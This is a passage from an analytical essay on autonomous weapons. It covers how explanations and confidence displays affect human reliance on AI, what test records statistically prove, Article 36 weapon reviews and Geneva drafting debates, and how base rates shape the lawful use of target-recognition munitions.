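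These tests did not involve targeting, but the same thing could happen there. Suppose an analyst's request mentions that the brigade commander already believes the truck is a launcher. The model also identifies it as a launcher and cites only the axles, the tubes and the bank. The commander then reads what looks like independent confirmation but partly repeats his own opinion, much as the Patriot units in 2003 mistook each other's reports for separate evidence. Removing such remarks from the request would protect against this better than asking the model whether they had influenced its answer.

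Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. If the model writes that the tubes are raised to firing position, an analyst can check the picture, whatever led the model to write it. Fok and Weld go further and argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, where an explanation's value depends on whether it helps a person verify the answer. That seems right for an operator deciding about one truck, but it is wrong for the engineer and the investigator, who need to find out what the model did and cannot do so from an explanation that is only plausible.

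### Why some explanations help and others do harm

An explanation can make people follow both good and bad advice more often. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns alerts about attacks on drones, measures the two effects separately. One measure is how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and the other is how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A useful explanation would raise one figure without lowering the other.

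The best-known negative result comes from civilian tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because otherwise people could do well simply by agreeing with it. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted influential words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

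On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, so people and the AI were correcting some of each other's errors. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88 per cent, not a significant difference. The average barely changed because the explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

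The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, explanations of its answer improved performance by 5 per cent over confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. Such explanations may do little harm when people can judge the case for themselves, but people also need them less in those cases.

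*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports conditions in which explanations clearly helped. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

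In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest, a 50 by 50 grid, it reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this difference to effort. Solving a small maze takes about as much work as checking the route, so the explanation saves little work. A large maze is tedious to solve, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly easy.

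Their other experiments support this account. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the coloured line but took more work to follow, and people who received them over-relied as much as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. This is modest evidence that higher stakes make people check more, at least when they have time.

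Fok and Weld found the same pattern across the research. They listed 29 comparisons from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three they also did so without explanations. This is not an independent test of the theory, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known and only five cases allowed verification. But the theory does explain two sets of findings that otherwise seem to contradict each other.

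The theory also indicates where explanations could help with targets. An analyst needs a long time to find a launcher in a hundred square kilometres of imagery, but can quickly look at a box that the software has drawn around one vehicle. The box works like the highlighted route if the picture is sharp enough for the analyst to see the pipes. If the picture is blurred, nobody can identify the shape in the box, and the analyst again has to trust the label.

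Explanations do not make every answer quick to verify. Fok and Weld point out that a bad route through a maze does not prove that no good route exists. Similarly, a box drawn on an image can help an analyst confirm that a launcher is present, but no highlighted area can confirm that there are no civilians nearby or that the software has missed nothing. To verify those answers, the analyst has to search the whole scene, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

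### What military tasks add

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a US Army Research Laboratory test of explanations in a simulated convoy. Participants supervised three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, while a software agent suggested changes of route. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Giving them the agent's reasons reduced complacency, measured here as accepting bad suggestions. But when the researchers added further, ambiguous information, complacency increased, performance fell and participants' trust became less well calibrated.

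In the second experiment, participants could also see on the map what might happen on the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The reasons probably helped in the first experiment because they supplied facts about a route that participants could not otherwise assess, and added little once the map showed those facts. The ambiguous details gave participants more to read without helping them decide, and in a busy task participants seem to have stopped trying.

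The 2003 article *The role of trust in automation reliance* examined a different kind of explanation, one about the system's weaknesses. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, apparently because a fault seemed less serious when they knew it had a cause. This corrected some of their unjustified distrust, but it also sometimes increased their trust when that was unwarranted.

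In the Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system, explanations made personnel less averse to the software's recommendations. That is an improvement only if the recommendations they accepted were right, because an explanation could produce the same result just by making people more willing to agree. None of these studies tested an autonomous weapon.

### Confidence, first judgements and practice with failures

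Simpler aids may help as much as explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, showing the AI's confidence was enough for a person and an AI together to outperform either alone. Some participants adopted a rule, such as accepting any answer with more than 85 per cent confidence. Such a rule works when confidence tracks accuracy. An operator who followed it would accept the AI's 87 per cent confidence and attack the truck.

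People may also treat confidence as a sign of authority. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) found that 41 participants in a target-detection task were more willing to comply with an aid when it was both labelled an expert and highly confident. That is reasonable if testing supports the label. A weapon display should therefore show a confidence figure only if testers have checked it in conditions like those of the attack, and it should indicate when conditions differ.

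Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Evidence on such "forcing" measures comes mainly from civilian tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a study in which these measures led people to reject more of an AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. The participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so armed forces that choose equipment by asking crews which display they prefer may choose one that crews perform worse with.

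Making a judgement first does not protect someone who has little to base it on. The students in the drone task did this and still often deferred to the AI. Writing down "truck, pipes" before the label appears would help an analyst looking at the truck, because the picture gives them a reason to resist the label, but an operator with a blurred image would be recording a guess.

Practice with failures has a similar weakness if people learn from it only that the system can fail. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments found out after every answer whether they were right. One person who had trusted the AI on two wrong answers about books stopped consulting it, and another who had made several mistakes about beer reviews began following it every time. Both changed how much they relied on the AI overall without learning to recognise a bad recommendation.

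Crews need to learn what the failures have in common. An instructor could show them twenty vehicles the classifier had mislabelled and let them discover that it makes mistakes on vehicles carrying long loads near earth banks. Puscas similarly recommends that training cover where a system is most vulnerable and how it changes from one environment to another. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it from weapon crews. Such training has a clear advantage over explaining individual outputs, because the operator of an autonomous weapon can use the lesson before launch, by keeping the weapon away from building sites.

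### Does transparency cost performance?

Many engineers assume that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand. Puscas repeats this view, describing readable models, such as simple weighted sums, as far less powerful than opaque ones. Marijan reports that others ask why anyone should use opaque networks in safety-critical work.

How much of an AI weapon can be explained depends largely on its input data. If the inputs are a few meaningful measurements, a readable model can often come close to the accuracy of an opaque one. The radar-hunting munition is an example, because people can inspect its signature library. Images are different, because no single pixel means anything and nobody has written rules that recognise vehicles nearly as well as a trained network. The trade-off between accuracy and readability is therefore real for the classifier that mislabelled the truck. It is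 much weaker for the software that determines what the weapon does with the label, and designers can keep that part readable with little loss of accuracy.

Many explanation tools, such as LIME and saliency maps, don't reduce a network's accuracy because they leave it unchanged. But Puscas warns that explanations may add to the workload of an operator with little time to read them. Marijan notes that revealing too much about how a system works could help others corrupt its data or interfere with it. This risk is a reason to control who sees the details, but it doesn't prevent a force from understanding its own weapons.

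Readable models do not necessarily help operators make better decisions either. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between models that were readable in themselves and opaque models with an explanation added afterwards. Readable models mainly benefit people who have time to study them, such as engineers and reviewers.

A readable classifier can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate than an opaque one, because a commander can avoid predictable errors. Suppose an opaque classifier causes five mistaken attacks in 100 missions, with no known pattern. A readable one causes eight, but engineers can see from its rules that long loads cause errors, and six of the eight occur in the ten missions near building sites. A commander who avoids building sites gives up those ten missions and is left with two mistaken attacks in 90, or about 2.2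 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the opaque classifier. Thorough testing might reveal a similar pattern in the opaque classifier's errors, even if nobody learns how it works.

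## How can testing and legal review show that a weapon deserves trust?

Testers can present a weapon with many targets and count its mistakes, which shows where it fails even if they don't understand its software. Crews cannot do this themselves, because they see too few engagements and often never learn what they hit. They have to rely on the testers and on the lawyers who approved the weapon.

### What a legal review decides

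Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A country that imports a weapon must reach its own conclusion, even if the exporting country has already approved the weapon. The article does not specify which officials must decide or what evidence they need, and it does not require them to publish the result.

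Published counts put the number of states that systematically review weapons at a few dozen at most, while the Protocol has more than 170 parties. Some states may review weapons without disclosing it. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the Geneva group in September 2026 that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones. The United States is an example of the latter, and the Lieber Institute reports that the US directive on autonomous weapons requires both legal review and realistic testing in relevant environments.

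Reviewers have traditionally asked whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause combatants needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For an artillery shell, they can answer these questions mostly from physical measurements, such as how far it lands from the aiming point and how far its fragments fly. A shell works much the same way whether it falls on a barracks or a school, so reviewers can approve it and leave the choice of target to the gunners.

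An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself. A munition might carry an ordinary warhead but use the classifier that mistook a pipe truck beside an earth bank for a missile launcher. Whether anyone could use it lawfully would depend on what the software identifies as a target, which changes with the surroundings. The reviewer therefore has to assess the weapon's behaviour as well as its physical effects. A conditional decision, such as approval for open desert and a ban near building sites, is usually better than a plain yes or no, and Article 36 leaves room for one.

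The article does not say what a state must do with a weapon that fails its review, although other rules forbid using it. A paragraph in an earlier draft of the Geneva report would have stopped states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. South Korea and Sweden wanted exceptions for small numbers of these weapons, for example to develop countermeasures, while Israel, Russia and Türkiye wanted the paragraph deleted. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch removed it on 3 September and said it might return in future negotiations.

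### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a munition identifies 300 test targets without a mistake. If it fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. Testers look for the failure rate at which so good a record would be only 5 per cent likely:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

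If a munition completes 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. A munition that failed more often would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 engagements would produce about 100 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The 95 per cent is how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this munition is safe.

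As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure put an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Showing that a weapon fails at most once in 10,000 engagements would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would be ruinously expensive if each trial destroyed a munition. Twenty live firings without a failure leave an upper limit of about 14 per cent. Testers therefore add cheaper trials, such as carrying the seeker on an aircraft without releasing it, running the software on recorded images, or simulating the whole attack.

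Many of these cheaper trials are not independent. Testers might run 300 trials, 30 at each of ten sites. If the munition's success depends entirely on the site, repeat trials at a site add nothing, so the testers have in effect tried ten cases. They can conclude only that the munition would fail at no more than about 26 per cent of similar sites.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If the munition correctly identifies three hundred launchers, testers still don't know how often it would attack a truck. To find out, they have to test it on trucks, including the kinds that look most like launchers. The number of mistaken attacks in the field will also depend on how many trucks the munition encounters for each launcher.

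### When the battlefield differs from the test

The 1 per cent limit applies only to engagements like those in the test. If the munition never fails in clear air but fails one time in five in blowing dust, and only six of the 300 trials took place in dust, it has about a 26 per cent chance of passing all 300. The limit would still be correct for that mix of conditions, in which the munition fails 0.4 per cent of the time. But if a commander uses it in dust for half of its engagements, it will fail 10 per cent of the time.

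Testing separately in dust would soon expose the problem, since 60 trials would produce about 12 failures. But testers would first have to think of dust, and the number of trials multiplies with each type of condition they add. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three kinds of target make 60 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 trials.

An enemy makes the statistics even less useful by choosing the conditions in which the munition operates. Soldiers who discover that it attacks trucks beside earth banks can park old trucks there to waste the munitions, or move their real launchers into the open. The munition would then face situations it handles badly far more often than it would in a random sample. Civilians also adapt. Drivers who have seen attacks on a road may travel at night or follow a military convoy in the hope of safety, and the test pictures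 may include neither. The confidence level accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample from the conditions tested, so it does not cover these changes in behaviour.

### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands?

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that reliability should be assessed for a particular task and user, because no weapon has a single reliability score. In his simplest example, a rifle judged only by how often it jams may jam least in a temperate forest, more in a swamp and most in a sandy desert. Yet a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may achieve more with it in the desert than an untrained person would in a laboratory.

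Wood extends the argument to prediction. A weapon is not reliable for a task if its users cannot predict what it will do, and an engineer can predict things that a layperson cannot. An anti-radiation missile generally flies toward the strongest radio source within its field of view and cannot tell a military emitter from a civilian one. Wood holds that if a crew fires it where both are transmitting and it hits the civilian one, the missile has behaved predictably and the crew has used it negligently. That charge is fair only if the crew could have known the missile's limits. Before 2003, for example, training for Patriot crews did not cover the system's known faults.

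Wood's argument is a good reason to distrust any single figure in a sales brochure. It also implies that testers should work with ordinary crews, some of them tired and hurried, as well as with the manufacturer's engineers. But not all of a weapon's reliability depends on its user. The crew's skill affects how often a munition ends up over pipe trucks, but not how often the classifier mislabels them once it is there.

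### Turning test results into instructions

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which test results support using a weapon. These conditions can include the type of target, terrain, weather, jamming, time in the air and software version. In Wood's example of a narrow envelope, a fully autonomous system clears an enemy trench within a short period and a purely military area. He thinks this may be permissible without direct supervision, much as shelling the trench would be.

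For the image-guided munition, invented test results might lead to the following limits and training.

| Test result | Limit on use | What crews practise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked none of 300 trucks in open desert by day | Approved for open desert by day | Setting the area and time limit |
| Attacked 9 of 60 pipe trucks beside earth banks | No use near building sites or quarries | Finding such sites on recent imagery |
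| Failed 12 of 60 trials in dust | No launch if dust is likely, and recall if it appears | Reading forecasts and recalling the munition |
| No trials in snow | No use in snow | Refusing a request to use it there |

The snow entry is the easiest to leave out, because testers have no bad result to report. Without it, a commander may assume the weapon is approved for use in snow. A warning such as "do not launch near quarries" is also more useful than "performance may fall in cluttered environments", which is true of almost any seeker, because a crew can look for quarries on a map. Designers can build some limits into the software, for example by blocking a launch if the chosen area overlaps a mapped quarry, but the map may be out of date.

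The Geneva draft also called for training and instructions. In den Bosch explained that these should reach the people in control of the system, who may differ from those in the wider chain of command. Britain wanted the text to mention operators in particular. In den Bosch's revision of 3 September asks states to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", not that anyone understands it, because he said understanding is difficult to ensure. A manual might satisfy that wording even if no crew had read it, so a force that wants calibrated trust would also have to test its crews on the weapon's envelope.

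### How realistic must a simulation be?

Before the September session, the ICRC urged states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The version states debated on 2 September referred only to simulations that could assess performance in operational environments. According to the United Nations transcript from that morning, In den Bosch said the drafters wanted to keep states from turning battlegrounds into testing grounds, and that delegations could not agree on what made a simulation realistic.

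Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which it thought clearer. Brazil would have preferred to keep "realistic" and warned against any further change that might suggest testing weapons in real operations. Ireland also wanted "realistic" restored, because it thought purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC proposed as a compromise that simulations should represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible, and Belgium, India, Panama and Singapore supported this.

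According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, while Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish how a weapon performs. The treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots had cautioned in March against relying on "realistic simulations".

Britain's point is reasonable for a simple weapon that testers can fire cheaply and often. For a weapon with an image classifier, simulation may be the only affordable way to cover 60 combinations of conditions. But a simulation contains only what its programmers thought to include, and if they do not know that the classifier relies on earth banks, they may leave the banks out. Testers can check a simulator by rerunning live trials in it to see whether it reproduces the failures as well as the successes.

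Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, made what may be the most important objection to the text. It opposed the loss of the word "variable", because a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of environments unlike those in which it would use the weapon. It suggested "representative and anticipated operational environments" instead. The arithmetic supports this objection, since making ten simulated villages more realistic does not increase the number of villages tested.

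### When an update needs a new review

Retraining a classifier can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Suppose an engineer adds pictures of empty earth banks to the training data so that a munition's classifier stops relying on the banks as a cue. On 1,000 test vehicles, the number of mistakes falls from 30 to 20. But the test includes 50 ambulances, and the new version mislabels eight of them as launchers, up from one. A reviewer who saw only the totals would approve a classifier that had become much worse at recognising ambulances, a task that is vital under IHL.

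Article 36 mentions only a "new" weapon, so whether a retrained weapon needs another review depends on whether it counts as new. The draft debated on 2 September would have settled this by requiring a further review of any change with a "substantial impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. The United Nations transcript of that morning's session records several states' positions. Russia wanted to delete the provision because it believed legal review already covered such changes. Chile also read Article 36 as covering them, but called the provision non-negotiable. Switzerland wanted to keep it because the paragraph on new weapons does not explicitly mention modifications. Pakistan thought the provision mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon.

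States also disagreed about the threshold. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep it so that minor changes would not automatically trigger a review. New Zealand replied that a state might need a review to find out whether a change was substantial. The United States proposed covering changes that could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or could substantially change the circumstances in which its use was lawful. This wording has the advantage of basing the threshold on a change's legal effect instead of the size of the software change, but a state would still need tests to determine that effect.

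Britain preferred "material", which it said legal reviewers know better, and In den Bosch used that word throughout his revised draft. New Zealand had also suggested the word, but the change does not resolve New Zealand's objection, because nobody can tell that the ambulance problem is material without looking for it. A more workable rule would require testers to run the old and new versions on the same scenes after every change and examine every case where the labels differ. Lawyers would then have to review the weapon again only if those differences affected protected people or objects, or changed the operating envelope.

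The Geneva wording does not oblige any state to do this. The United Nations recorded that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. In November, states pledged to develop new rules within two years, but The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that they left open whether the rules would be binding.

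### Secrecy, speed and suppliers' claims

States have a good reason to keep some test results secret. An enemy who knew that a munition fails in dust could wait for dusty weather or raise dust with vehicles. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the Geneva report requires states to share source code or training data. The United Arab Emirates and Chile insisted that any exchange of review practices be voluntary, and the UAE wanted safeguards for national security and commercial information. Britain valued this exchange more than the rest of the provision on new weapons, because sharing practices could build international confidence in how states conduct reviews.

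A state can explain its methods without publishing a weapon's weak points. It could say how many trials it requires, whether it tests each environment separately, and whether the reviewers are independent of the office buying the weapon. Outsiders still could not check a particular result and would have to take it on trust. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from the state's own reviewers, commanders and crews, since knowing a munition's envelope helps the people launching it to use it properly.

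Reviewing updates quickly enough is a harder problem. If an enemy introduces a new decoy, a unit may need an update within days, and a full review could leave it using software that the enemy already knows how to fool. Automated comparisons between versions can shorten the delay, and reviewers can agree beforehand which kinds of change need only those tests. But developers who keep adjusting a model to pass the same test scenes may end up with one that handles those scenes well and others badly. Testers therefore need to keep some scenes from developers and continue adding new ones. The procedure would not work for a weapon that kept learning during operations, because no one would have tested the version making the attack.

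States are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster, according to a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute listed by UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office. The institute argues that states should also use these changes to carry out their legal obligations. One way is to require access to the supplier's test data in the contract, since a buyer may have little power to demand it after paying.

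Buyers need this access because selective reporting can make a weapon look more reliable than it is. A supplier might develop ten versions of a munition, each with a failure rate of 1 per cent, and test each one 300 times. The chance that at least one version has no failures in its tests is about 40 per cent. If the supplier shows the buyer only that version's results, the claim of 95 per cent confidence no longer holds, even though every reported figure may be true.

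IHLYI, an observer organisation at the Geneva talks, asked states to consider how to oversee the companies and data providers involved in these weapons without creating new obligations for companies in the text. A buyer can do much of the oversight of testing by fixing the software version, the number of trials and the definition of failure in advance, then running its own trials on scenes the supplier has never seen.

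## What must an operator understand to respect distinction?

Distinction applies to an attack in a particular place, so a weapon's test results are not enough on their own. An operator or commander has to know what the weapon treats as a target, how often it mistakes protected people and objects for targets, and whether testers measured that rate in conditions like those of the attack. Even if they did, an error rate that does little harm in one district can be disastrous in another.

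### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, illustrates the idea with landmines. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also fit its profile. Other weapons respond to heat, sound, radar signals or learned image features, and their profiles can also include things nobody meant to attack. Narrowing a profile to exclude such things usually makes the weapon miss more intended targets.

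Commanders need to know which things in the area would trigger a strike, including unintended ones, but the campaign group does not expect them to know the sensor values. Commanders depend on testers to look for the unintended triggers. If testers try a heat-seeking munition only on armoured vehicles, a commander may wrongly conclude that it would not strike buses.

Learned profiles make this harder because false matches may not look like the target to a person. Few crews would guess that an earth bank could make a weapon mistake a truck for a missile launcher. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that explanation tools would help people find a weapon's limits but would not improve its ability to distinguish.

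### Radars, vehicles and people

A hostile radar is an easy target to define because the signal that the Harpy detects is also what makes the radar a military objective. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided munition that recognises targets by learned visual features. Such a weapon uses a vehicle's shape as a proxy for its legal status, so it can distinguish lawful targets only as reliably as shape indicates status. Shape is a reliable indicator for tanks but less so for utility trucks, even with a sharper camera. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over while civilians flee in trucks of a similar shape.

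People are harder still, because their protection often depends on what they are doing and why. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part and soldiers may attack him. They may not attack him if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain, although a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

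Soldiers are also protected once they surrender or once wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. There is no legally agreed gesture of surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded man may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A soldier can become protected seconds before a strike. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations.

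One objection is that shelling an occupied trench can be lawful even though an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either. Wood made a similar comparison when he suggested that an autonomous system might lawfully clear a trench in a purely military area. The absence of civilians removes much of the difficulty. But soldiers surrender and lie wounded in trenches under assault, and a weapon that searches a trench for individuals may find them in that state. Gunners can stop firing when an observer sees raised hands, so the comparison is fair only if the autonomous weapon operates briefly or someone can stop it as quickly.

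### One specification in three districts

Suppose an autonomous munition recognises military vehicles by their shape and can strike any vehicle it flags. In tests it flagged 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones. A commander is considering using it in an area with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. The munition would flag 19 of the 20 military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so about half the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

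| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |

The general formula, with $b$ for the share of vehicles that are military, $s$ for the share of military vehicles flagged and $f$ for the share of civilian vehicles flagged, is

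$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

The munition is the same in every row, but it deserves a different degree of trust in each. A commander who has watched it perform well against an armoured brigade, with 200 military vehicles in the area, could badly over-trust it a week later in a district the brigade has left. Article 36 notes that the chance of such a weapon striking a military vehicle can depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. The operator therefore needs an estimate of local traffic as well as the test report, and that estimate may be out of date by the time the munition arrives.

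Overall accuracy does not show how often the munition's flags are wrong. With 20 military vehicles, the munition classifies about 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but so would a broken munition that never flagged anything. The most useful improvement would be a lower rate of false flags. Raising detection from 95 to 100 per cent would increase the share of correct flags only from 49 to about 51 per cent, whereas cutting the rate of false flags from 2 to 0.2 per cent would increase it to about 91 per cent.

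These calculations are valid only if the test rates also apply in the field. If local civilians drive old army trucks, the munition may flag far more than 2 per cent of their vehicles.

### Verification

Verification applies to the particular object struck, so a general classification is not enough. In an example from Sari, knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. International appeals judges took the same approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo, when they rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the military character of whole zones.

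Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, but the law does not require them to be right every time. The drafters of Additional Protocol I considered a rule that attackers "shall ensure" they had identified a military objective, but settled on feasibility because an absolute duty seemed unrealistic. Among national manuals, Denmark's calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another, and Norway's requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

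Gathering intelligence before launch can increase the share of a munition's flags that are correct, with no change to the software. Suppose reconnaissance finds 15 of the 20 military vehicles on a forest track used by 45 civilian ones. If the commander confines the munition to that track, about 94 per cent of its flags should be right. This works only if the intelligence is accurate and the vehicles stay on the track.

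The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If a crew could instead use a drone with a video link to look at each vehicle before firing, the rules on precautions may require it to do so. This argument matters most when the autonomous weapon is merely convenient, because a crew may have no such alternative if jamming has cut every video link.

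### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, and some doubt nearly always remains in war.

States have filled the gap with different standards of certainty, as Sari documents. Britain gives a potential target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and excludes mere speculation. Its manual adds that being a male of military age does not by itself make someone a target. An ICRC commentary calls for attackers to seek more information even when the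 doubt is slight, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons amplify such long-standing differences.

Norway's standard is the easiest to compare with the worked example. If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, a flagged vehicle has a 49 per cent chance of being military, so a flag alone falls just short of the standard. If 200 are military, a flag alone easily meets it. If a commander took reasonable certainty to mean 90 per cent, about 16 per cent of the vehicles in the area would have to be military before a flag alone was enough. No state has adopted that figure, and commanders usually have other evidence too. But the calculation shows that whether a flag removes the doubt depends on the share of vehicles in the area that are military,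 as well as on the weapon.

Sari favours a moving threshold, in which the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A soldier can apply such a standard at the moment of firing, but with an autonomous weapon, somebody has to turn it into a setting beforehand. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 70 per cent of military vehicles but just 0.1 per cent of civilian ones. In the district with 20 military vehicles, it would flag 14 of them and about one civilian vehicle, so about 93 per cent of its flags would be right. It would also miss five more military vehicles than the looser setting. Choosing the setting is a legal decision as much as an engineering one, and an operator who does not know who made it cannot tell how the weapon will treat a doubtful case.

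Some proposals would instead have weapons hold fire when they detect something protected, such as an ambulance. That could prevent some strikes, but the advocacy group Article 36 warns that it can reverse the presumption of civilian status. The law protects an object in doubt even if it bears no recognisable sign. If a weapon spares only what matches a list of protected things, civilians have to make themselves recognisable to its sensors, and an unmarked car carrying a wounded child may not be spared. Fighters who learn what the weapon avoids may also disguise their trucks with red crosses.

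### When unpredictability makes an attack indiscriminate

Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. An attack with an autonomous weapon can fail either test because the users cannot predict what the weapon will do.

The failure of direction is clearest when a commander does not know what will trigger a strike. If nobody has checked whether the heat-seeking munition reacts to buses, a commander who launches it over a busy road may intend to hit tanks but has no good reason to expect that it will. The ICRC compares this to firing blind. It has the same concern about software that keeps learning after launch, because the profile the commander relied on may no longer be in use.

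The failure to limit effects concerns where, when and how widely the weapon may strike. A munition might drift outside its assigned area, or stay armed after its target convoy has gone and farmers have returned to the road. Swarms raise a similar problem, because many machines reacting to one another may behave in ways that none does alone. The ICRC objects that users could predict such a swarm's behaviour only in probabilities. That alone cannot make a swarm unlawful, since gunners also predict where shells will fall only in probabilities. The stronger objection is that a swarm's behaviour may change with every new situation, whereas gunners have measured the spread of their shells.

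*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concludes that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if people cannot sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, the Geneva draft under discussion in March 2026 treated autonomous weapons as inherently indiscriminate if users could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack. Article 51 mentions only limiting effects, but it is hard to see how users could limit effects they had not anticipated.

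A predictable attack can still be unlawful. In the district with 20 military vehicles, the commander can predict that about half the strikes will hit civilian vehicles. The weapon would have selected those vehicles as targets, so the harm would not be collateral in the usual sense. The ICRC regards an attack as indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Read literally, this would also rule out an attack in the district with 200 military vehicles, where 16 civilian vehicles would match. A state that asks only whether each target is more likely than not to be lawful might accept that attack. The treaty does not specify what rate of foreseeable mistakes is too high, so better test data will not settle this disagreement.

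Lawyers also disagree about when the weapon itself, rather than a particular attack, is unlawful. The ICRC says a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Salmanowitz reports that many experts, including those at the US Department of Defense, think some lawful uses are enough. A munition that can be used lawfully over open desert but not in towns would pass this second test, but it would pass the ICRC's only if its users normally kept it out of towns.

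### Could a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

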